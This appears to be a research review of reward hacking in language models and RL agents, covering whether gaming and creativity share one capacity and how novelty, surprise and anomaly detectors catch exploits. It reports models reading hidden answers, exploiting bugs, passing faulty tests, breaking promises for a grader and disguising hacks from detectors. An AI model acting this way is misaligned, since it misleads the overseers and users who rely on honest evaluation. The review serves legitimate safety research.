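Exploit rates fell steadily as the answer to the Wordle game became harder to reach. The versions ranged from one where the prompt told the model where the answer was to one where the answer was encrypted and hidden among many other files. Qwen and Kimi used the answer in every run when the prompt revealed its location, and never used it otherwise.

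That may not be a clean separation between willingness to use an exploit and ability to find it, for two reasons. A player who is told where the answer is may reasonably take this as permission to look. And in the next-easiest version, finding the answer required only listing the files in the starting folder, which Qwen and Kimi could surely have done, so they may never have looked for it.

The software that detected exploits counted opening the answer file as an exploit, so it cannot distinguish finding the answer from using it. Bugs are more informative because a model can notice one and leave it alone. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug in the Wordle code, decided not to use it because that would break the rules, and went back to ordinary guessing. But it kept investigating where the game stored the secret word, so its restraint seems to have applied to only one kind of exploit.

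The same distinction appears in repeated play. Three models played series of ten Wordle games, remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the models now knew where to look, so finding the answer took no effort. Because the result covers only models that had already used an exploit, it is weak evidence about models that find one and decline to use it.

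Letting a model reason for longer before it acts is a more direct way to increase its search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this on six models, giving some of them about 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) in one condition and 16,000 in the other. All six gamed the settings more overall at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, longer reasoning made the two Claude models game less, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. With no reasoning, the Claude models gamed at least as much as at the highest level.

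So reasoning seems able to lead a model to a loophole it would otherwise have missed, and also to make it reconsider one it would otherwise have used. The one-capacity view does not obviously explain the second effect. The shared-search view allows for both, but does not predict which will be larger.

### Whether better players exploit more

If creative problem solving and gaming were the same ability, the models that win most often without exploits should also use exploits most often. Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games and recorded how often each model used an exploit and how often it won the games in which it used none. The table gives the averages for six of the models.

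| Model | Exploit rate | Win rate without exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won about equally often, but GLM-5.1 exploited the games nearly three times as much. Across all 12 models, the correlation between exploiting and winning fairly is about 0.33, based on the published averages. It falls to about 0.08 without Gemma, which rarely did either.

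A weak correlation counts against the one-capacity view, but it does not prove independence. On the shared-search view, an exploit requires both finding a loophole and using it, and taking logarithms turns the product of these chances into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{exploit}) = \log P(\text{find}) + \log P(\text{use} \mid \text{find}).$$

Suppose the two terms on the right vary independently between models, with standard deviations $\sigma_F$ for finding and $\sigma_U$ for using. The correlation between exploiting and finding, measured on this logarithmic scale, is then

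$$\frac{\sigma_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_U^2}}.$$

If the ability to find loopholes and the willingness to use them vary equally, this is about 0.71. If willingness varies three times as much, it is about 0.32. Large differences in willingness can therefore hide a shared ability almost completely. Such differences are plausible because gaming rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests of leading models.

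The win rate is also an imperfect measure of creative ability. Winning at Wordle takes skill but rarely an unusual idea. And because models exploit more in harder games, the games they played fairly may have been easier than average, which would inflate the win rates of the models that exploit most.

The figures also suggest that gaming is not a single capacity, because a model that often uses one kind of exploit may never use another. OpenAI's o3 opened hidden answers in 29.1% of series but never read its opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 opened hidden answers in 10% of series and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden answer but exploited bugs in 40% of series.

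### What reinforcement learning changes

The best evidence that ability and gaming rise together comes from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming increased in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% increase would raise a rate from 20% to 54%. On average, gaming rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301%, or about fourfold, in coding settings. One possible reason for the difference is that the training contained many coding tasks.

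The same kind of training makes models better at mathematics and programming. Some of the increase in gaming may reflect this greater ability, since the untrained models sometimes made too little progress in complicated settings to get a chance to cheat. After training, the models also wrote more often about features of the task that made gaming possible. The researchers cannot tell whether the models noticed these features more often or only mentioned them more.

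Two things can rise together during training without being the same capacity. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation that shows how. A simple policy chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action has a hidden quality *z*, and its chance of earning a reward is

$$q = \sigma(\alpha z),$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α sets how strongly quality matters. The actions also have a trait that never affects the reward but is statistically associated with quality. Training favours the better actions, and the trait can spread with them.

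Suppose 60% of good solutions and 20% of poor ones have some trait. A model that chooses good solutions half the time shows the trait 40% of the time. If training raises the share of good solutions to 95%, the trait appears 58% of the time, even though training never rewarded the trait itself. Similarly, training might reward careful attention to the details of a task, which might help a model solve more problems and also notice more loopholes.

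Training can also reward gaming directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, such as a misleading measure of success or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Reinforcement learning may even change what a model tends to aim for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, before any safety training. They tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, to reward. Because the two usually coincide, they made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents in which the two conflict. One copy's documents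 said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. For a late version of o3, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The two late copies started with the same abilities, so what they had learned about the grader probably explains most of the difference between them.

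Breaking a promise takes no creativity, so this experiment measures disposition rather than search. It supports the shared-search view's claim that disposition matters, which the one-capacity view leaves out. In another test, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Documents about the grader's preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Training the model to cheat in one setting seems to have made it more responsive to graders in others.

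The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yet Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had found that a version of Olmo 3 gamed specifications 32% more after its final training, which included reinforcement learning. If both results hold, a model can start to exploit more loopholes without attending more to what its grader rewards.

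### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

Training a model on a wide variety of tasks may not prevent gaming, even if it keeps any single loophole from being useful for long. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

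For a fixed number of training attempts, adding environments reduces how often a narrow trick can be rewarded, but not how often a general strategy can. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in 100 of them, but with 100 environments that falls to 10. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and providing it, can earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at first.

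Like seeking reward, breaking a problem into parts and checking one's own work help in most environments, so varied training should favour them too. General problem solving and reward-seeking would then grow together but remain distinct. This suggests that it may be possible to remove reward-seeking without removing problem solving, though the argument provides no method for doing so.

### Exploits that come from too little search

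So far the evidence has mostly concerned whether better search leads to more exploits, but some exploits seem to come from searching too little. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which separate the reward the agent observes from a hidden score. Each model saw a map and chose where to move.

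In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to go round a circuit and earns points for entering certain squares in the right direction. GPT-5 mini stepped back and forth over one of these squares and never completed a lap. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B completed laps and averaged 48.4 on the hidden score, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5 mini. It also earned more of the observed reward, 24.1 compared with 9.4, so GPT-5 mini's loop was a poor solution even by the objective it was exploiting.

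Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the same task. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 by looping, but their hidden scores ended near zero. Training reinforced the loop because the models found it immediately and never tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the map and head for the nearest reward, so it is unlikely to try anything else.

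Several attempts to widen the search in this and similar tasks included a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but settled on the same unsafe shortcut once it found it. A small bonus for less predictable output did not help, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. The search has been shown to be too narrow to find the alternative, but nobody has shown that better search would have prevented these exploits.

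The shared-search view is complicated by the fact that the effect of better search depends on whether the loophole is easier or harder to reach than the intended solution. The loop in Boat Race was easy to reach, as the flipped block probably was for Popov and colleagues' robot arm, so a wider search might have found the intended solution instead. But a subtle bug in a simulator may be so hard to find that only a very thorough search reaches it. An experiment that pools both kinds of loophole could easily show no overall effect, even if search strongly affects each kind.

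Çağatan and Zhao's results also show how hard it is to infer a disposition from a score. In one environment, the agent should not avoid a square that may shut it down. The reasoning version of Qwen scored very well, but only because it mistook the square for an object to collect. In another environment, the agent receives a penalty for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. All four models tested without extra training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that they had not worked out the penalty, rather than that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

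### The measurement that is missing

To find out whether exploits can be removed without losing creativity, researchers need to measure both. No published study appears to have tested whether a change that reduces exploits also reduces unusual legitimate solutions.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings could not have revealed a loss of creative problem solving. In the coding tasks, for example, no correct program can pass the faulty test, and in the sales task no accurate records can reach the quota, so a model that stops gaming these tasks has no clever alternative to find. Roth and colleagues' games do have legitimate solutions, but their win rates do not distinguish ordinary wins from inventive ones.

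The nearest evidence is an extra test by Çağatan and Zhao, who told a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning that the aim in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its observed reward from −19.9 to 6.8, so clearer instructions improved its performance by both measures. But completing laps is the ordinary solution, and a model that starts with a negative observed reward is not exploiting the objective very successfully.

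Shared search explains the current evidence best. The strict one-capacity view does not easily explain the effect of instructions or the large differences between equally skilled models. Full independence does not easily explain why reasoning training improved the models' abilities and also increased gaming in all four pairs, although hitchhiking could explain some of that. The evidence for a separate disposition is much stronger than the evidence for a shared search, because most of these exploits were easy to find. The experiments on people are similar in that they mainly measured willingness to cheat.

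Researchers could also test this with tasks that contain both a loophole and a good solution nobody expects. They could run the same model with and without an instruction against exploits, and count the exploits and the unexpected good solutions. If the instruction removed only the exploits, the strict view that both come from one capacity would be untenable. If it also removed the unexpected good solutions, the defender's reply about a suppressed ability would look much stronger.

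The result might depend on how the ban is worded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade one particular exploit at a time, which probably limits creativity only a little, but they point out that designers in practice will not know every exploit in advance. In their strictest prompts, Roth and colleagues instead forbade "unintended behaviors" in general. Such a ban covers exploits that nobody has thought of, but taken literally it would also forbid Move 37, since nobody at DeepMind intended it.

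## Whether measures of novelty and surprise can tell a loophole from a discovery

To count an optimizer's unexpected good solutions, researchers need a way to recognise them. Several formulas measure how new or surprising something is, and a program can apply them to thousands of solutions, more than anyone has time to read. But exploits and discoveries can both score highly, so the formulas are useful only alongside a separate judgement of value.

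### Novelty, surprise and changed beliefs

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish novelty from surprise, which people often confuse. Something is novel if you have not come across it before, which you judge by consulting your memory. It is surprising if it conflicts with what you expected. For example, an old friend is not novel, but can surprise you by turning up at your door.

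A common way to measure the novelty of a solution $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar known examples, $x_1$ to $x_k$:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,x_i).$$

The distance $d$ depends on how we describe the solutions. Cully and colleagues sorted their collection of gaits by foot contact. An ordinary gait might have six values of 0.5 and the elbow walk has six zeros, so the straight-line distance between them is √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.22. If we described gaits only by their speed, the elbow walk might hardly seem novel.

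Surprise, in its simplest form, is improbability under a model of what will happen:

$$\text{surprise}(o) = -\log_2 p(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability that the model gave to the observation $o$. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. At DeepMind's odds of 1 in 10,000, Move 37 scores 13.3 bits.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a third measure, *Bayesian surprise*, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If the observer gives each hypothesis $M$ a probability $P(M)$ before seeing the data $D$, and $P(M \mid D)$ afterwards, then

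$$\text{Bayesian surprise}(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}.$$

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's example of a television that shows random static. Every frame is a different pattern, so every frame is extremely improbable. The first may convince you that the television has lost its signal, but you learn nothing from the later ones, so their Bayesian surprise is close to zero. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* explains the difference with an equation in which improbability is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the observer has updated their beliefs. With static, nearly all of the improbability comes from this remaining uncertainty.

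Suppose a researcher like Feldt thinks there is a 1% chance that a simulator has a serious fault. A near-perfect score on the first day has a 99% chance of appearing if there is a fault and a 1% chance if there is not. The table shows what happens if three independent runs all produce such a score. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Run | Belief in a fault before | Belief in a fault after | Surprise | Bayesian surprise |
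|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 50% | 5.7 bits | 2.33 wows |
| Second | 50% | 99% | 1.0 bit | 0.92 wows |
| Third | 99% | 99.99% | 0.03 bits | 0.01 wows |

Both measures depend on the observer. Lehman and colleagues likewise defined surprise as part of the experimenter's own experience. The formulas still depend on someone's expectations and only require that they be written down.

### Which expectation an exploit breaks

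Maher, Brady and Fisher (2013), in *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design*, treat novelty, value and surprise as separate parts of an evaluation. Grace and Maher (2014), in *What to expect when you’re expecting*, describe novelty, surprise and the transformation of a domain as different kinds of unexpectedness. These kinds differ in whether a new item violates expectations about the item itself, the direction in which its domain is developing, or the rules that determine what can belong to the domain.

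Exploits can violate each of these. The flipped block was an unexpected item, Feldt's controllers appeared earlier in the course of the work than expected, and the evolved radio broke a rule about what a circuit's behaviour can depend on.

This is more informative than a single score because a researcher can see which assumption to re-examine. It still does not separate exploits from discoveries, because both violate the same kinds of expectation. Among discoveries, Move 37 was an unexpected item, and Kekulé's ring broke a rule about what a molecule could be.

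### Ritchie's criteria and a ridiculous artist

Ritchie's 18 criteria for judging creative programs include value from the start. Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, sets them out and then tries to break them. As in Ritchie's version of the Creative Systems Framework, each output $x$ gets separate ratings from 0 to 1, here for how typical it is of its kind, $\text{typ}(x)$, and how good it is, $\text{val}(x)$. Most of the criteria are averages or proportions based on these ratings, and some compare the outputs with an *inspiring set*, the known examples that influenced the program. The criterion closest to the subject of exploits is the proportion of the results $R$ that are good but untypical:

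$$\frac{|\{x \in R : \text{val}(x) \ge \gamma \text{ and } \text{typ}(x) \le \tau\}|}{|R|},$$

where γ and τ are thresholds that the evaluator chooses.

Suppose a program like GenProg makes 100 repairs that pass its tests. Four of them are untypical, and three of those four return an empty list. The program scores 4% if a repair only has to pass the tests to count as good, but 1% if it also has to sort the user's numbers. The criterion can distinguish exploits from discoveries only because someone has already done so when rating value.

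Ventura tests the criteria on an imaginary program called RASTER, short for Ridiculous Artist Supporting Thought Experiment Realization. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random, then compares the result with a random picture from the web, reduced to black and white. It repeats this until the two are close enough, then returns the image it generated. All that matters in this task is whether people can recognise a scene, so Ventura uses one rating for both typicality and value. As a result, many of the criteria are redundant and no image can be good but untypical.

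The remaining three criteria are that the average rating is high, that a large share of the images have high ratings, and that the program does more than copy its inspiring set, which is empty for RASTER. RASTER satisfies all three as the required match becomes closer. A second version, iRASTER, breeds its candidates from example images and satisfies six of the seven criteria.

Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative, and suggests adding a criterion for efficiency, such as the share of generated images that a system keeps. RASTER would score very low, since its chance of exactly matching a given picture is about 1 in 10^47,412 per attempt. But an efficiency criterion would not help to exclude exploits, because optimizers often find them quickly.

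### An exploit and a discovery with the same score

Suppose a language model is learning to repair a sorting program. Before training, one in 1,024 of its attempts passes the tests with a program that returns an empty list, and one in 1,024 passes with a faster way to sort that nobody had expected. The rest fail. Both passing attempts have a surprise of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and both earn a reward of 1.

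Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. In the ideal case, the chance of an output $y$ after training is

$$p_{\text{after}}(y) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is its reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of each successful repair by e⁵, or about 148, relative to the failures.

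| Repair | Chance before training | Surprise | Reward | Chance after training | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 0.1% | 10 bits | 1 | 11.3% | 0 |
| New sorting method | 0.1% | 10 bits | 1 | 11.3% | 1 |

*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, states the general result that if two outputs are equally probable under the reference model, only the measured reward can make one more probable than the other after training. In this example the rewards are equal too, so only the last column distinguishes the repairs.

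Bayesian surprise can fail to separate the two repairs because it combines all the changes in the user's beliefs into one number, which could be the same for both. The user learns from the empty list that the tests were written carelessly, and from the other repair that sorting can be faster. Looking at which belief changed would separate the repairs, because the user already thinks that faults in the tests are bad and faster sorting is good.

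The judgement of value also has to be independent of the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose genuine and exploitative answers can both earn high scores. One solution for code is to run extra tests that the model has not seen, but human reviewers in *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a few programs passed the hidden tests without genuinely solving the problem.

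A second evaluator may also have a blind spot. *CriticHack* (2026) examines a learned reward called Robometer, which scores how well a robot has done its task. Over 20,992 attempts, it gave an average score of 0.651 to successes and 0.137 to most kinds of failure, but 0.701 to attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object. Robometer looked reliable when the researchers pooled all the failures, because it scored a random success higher than a random failure about 81% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, it scored the success higher only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

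### Finding what a person should inspect

The best case for these measures is that they can help a busy researcher choose which results to examine, even if they cannot recognise a discovery. A high score can prompt a closer look, much as implausibly good controllers led Feldt to check his simulator. The researcher then judges the result's value.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this idea into a test for detecting reward hacking. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, which people had checked and found acceptable, and asked it to pick out harmful policies by how far they departed from the trusted one. As an unknown policy controlled traffic or set Covid restrictions in a simulator, the detector repeatedly compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. One of its measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

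$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, A), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $A$ is their average. KL is the same measure used in Bayesian surprise to compare old and new beliefs. Measured in bits, the result is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.

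Pan and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over time scored 88.9% on one traffic task but only 45.2% on the Covid task. Another, which used the range of a different distance, scored 88.1% on the Covid task and 57.1% on a traffic task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. The exact figures are uncertain because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but no detector was reliable on every task.

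Later work has looked for better ways to measure the departure. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model on human preferences between answers and designed it to discard information that had no bearing on those preferences. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers, $s$. They measure how far this lies from the answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

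$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer departs from ordinary ones, and it counts a departure as larger in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, the threshold that Miao and colleagues suggest mistakenly flags about 1% of them. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked consistently stood out from ordinary answers on this measure.

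The effect did not appear in a standard reward model. Distance seems to have worked here because Miao and colleagues measured it in a space that human preferences had shaped. Their success therefore supports the need for a judgement of value, which in this case preceded the distance measurement.

Departure can also help developers choose what to reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied models that earn one reward for correct answers and another for something easier, such as brevity. When they added the two rewards together, one model learned to give a very short guess. So they first trained the model briefly on each reward alone, then gave priority to the reward that changed it least. In all their settings, this gave priority to correctness without anyone specifying which reward mattered most. In one experiment with a brevity reward, it raised the share of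 problems the model solved within four attempts from 22% to 58%. The method assumes that easily exploited rewards cause larger changes, but a reward that taught a model a new way to solve problems might also change it a great deal.

Other detectors read a record of what the model did, so they can consider the task's purpose. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from several collections. The best had an AUROC of 96.2%. The models wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of innocent examples. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long tasks with tools, where they missed many more exploits.

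When exploits are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain an exploit, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2.2% of the rest. It flags 308 records, of which 218 contain no exploit. This would still help a person looking for exploits to inspect, who could read 308 records instead of 10,000, but a developer who automatically punished every flagged model would usually do so wrongly.

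Such tools can also reveal previously unknown loopholes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how early in its reasoning a model could already give an answer that earns the reward, since a shortcut usually needs less reasoning than a real solution. Grouping answers by this score helped the researchers find such loopholes in a dataset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether detectors can identify when hacking begins during training. General-purpose coding agents often noticed that a model was hacking, but they dated the start too late, or too early because of superficial signs.

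### Familiar exploits and suspicious discoveries

A detector that flags unusual behaviour will miss an exploit that has become common. In the faulty simulator example, the third near-perfect score caused almost no surprise, although the controllers were as dangerous as before. Similarly, if most agents in a team have copied the same cheat, a detector that uses the majority's behaviour as its baseline will flag the honest agents instead.

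Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They showed language models 517 records of coding work, either one at a time or in groups. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups, on a measure that penalises both missed exploits and false alarms. The more common exploits were in a group, the less comparison helped the models recognise them.

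The trusted reference model may itself exploit the loophole. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that, in the ideal case described above, training preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally rewarded answers. If an eighth of the reference model's rewarded answers to a question are exploits, an eighth of the trained model's will be too, so comparing only the two models' successful answers would reveal no difference.

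Real training follows the ideal only loosely. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a small model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At first, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the figure fell to 2.5%. When all the problems shared the same one, it ended at 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Comparison with the reference model might therefore reveal an exploit that works on every problem, but not reliably.

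The opposite mistake is to treat a discovery as a fault. Pan and colleagues' trusted policies were acceptable but not the best possible, so a much better policy would also have to differ from them. If the trusted policy modeled how professionals play Go, Move 37 would be an obvious anomaly.

In another of Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents departed from normal play in both good and bad ways. The agents were trained on the video game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and normally scores by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but judged them by the game's own score. The larger agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game continued. Pan and colleagues did not run their detectors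 on this game, but flying peacefully and staying still are both far from normal play, so a measure of distance alone would not show which was better.

Keeping a new policy close to a trusted one has a similar drawback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a strong penalty for departing from the trusted policy limits how well the new one can do, unless the trusted policy was already good. With a weaker penalty, the new policy can improve more but can also exploit the reward more easily.

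### What happens when the score becomes a target

These measures are most useful when nothing is trying to score well on them. An agent rewarded for improbable observations could collect rewards forever by watching television static. Researchers have used Bayesian surprise as a "curiosity reward" partly because it avoids this problem, as Barto and colleagues explain. The reward from static fades because the agent has nothing to learn from it. But this depends on the agent having a good model of the world. An agent that kept forgetting what it had learned could be surprised by the same thing repeatedly.

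Rewarding a model for looking normal creates the opposite incentive. Miao and colleagues use their distance as a penalty during training, which discourages exploits that stand out but would miss one that resembled an ordinary answer. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a policy trained against an anomaly detector would learn to evade it, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that detection can lead models to disguise what they are doing.

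A judgement of value can also be exploited if the program can influence the judge. Ventura notes that people's ratings of art change over time and asks whether a creative program might deliberately change them in its own favour. Human artists promote their work too, and nobody thinks that makes the work less creative. But a program that raised its ratings only by persuading the judges would have found a loophole in the measure that was supposed to detect loopholes.
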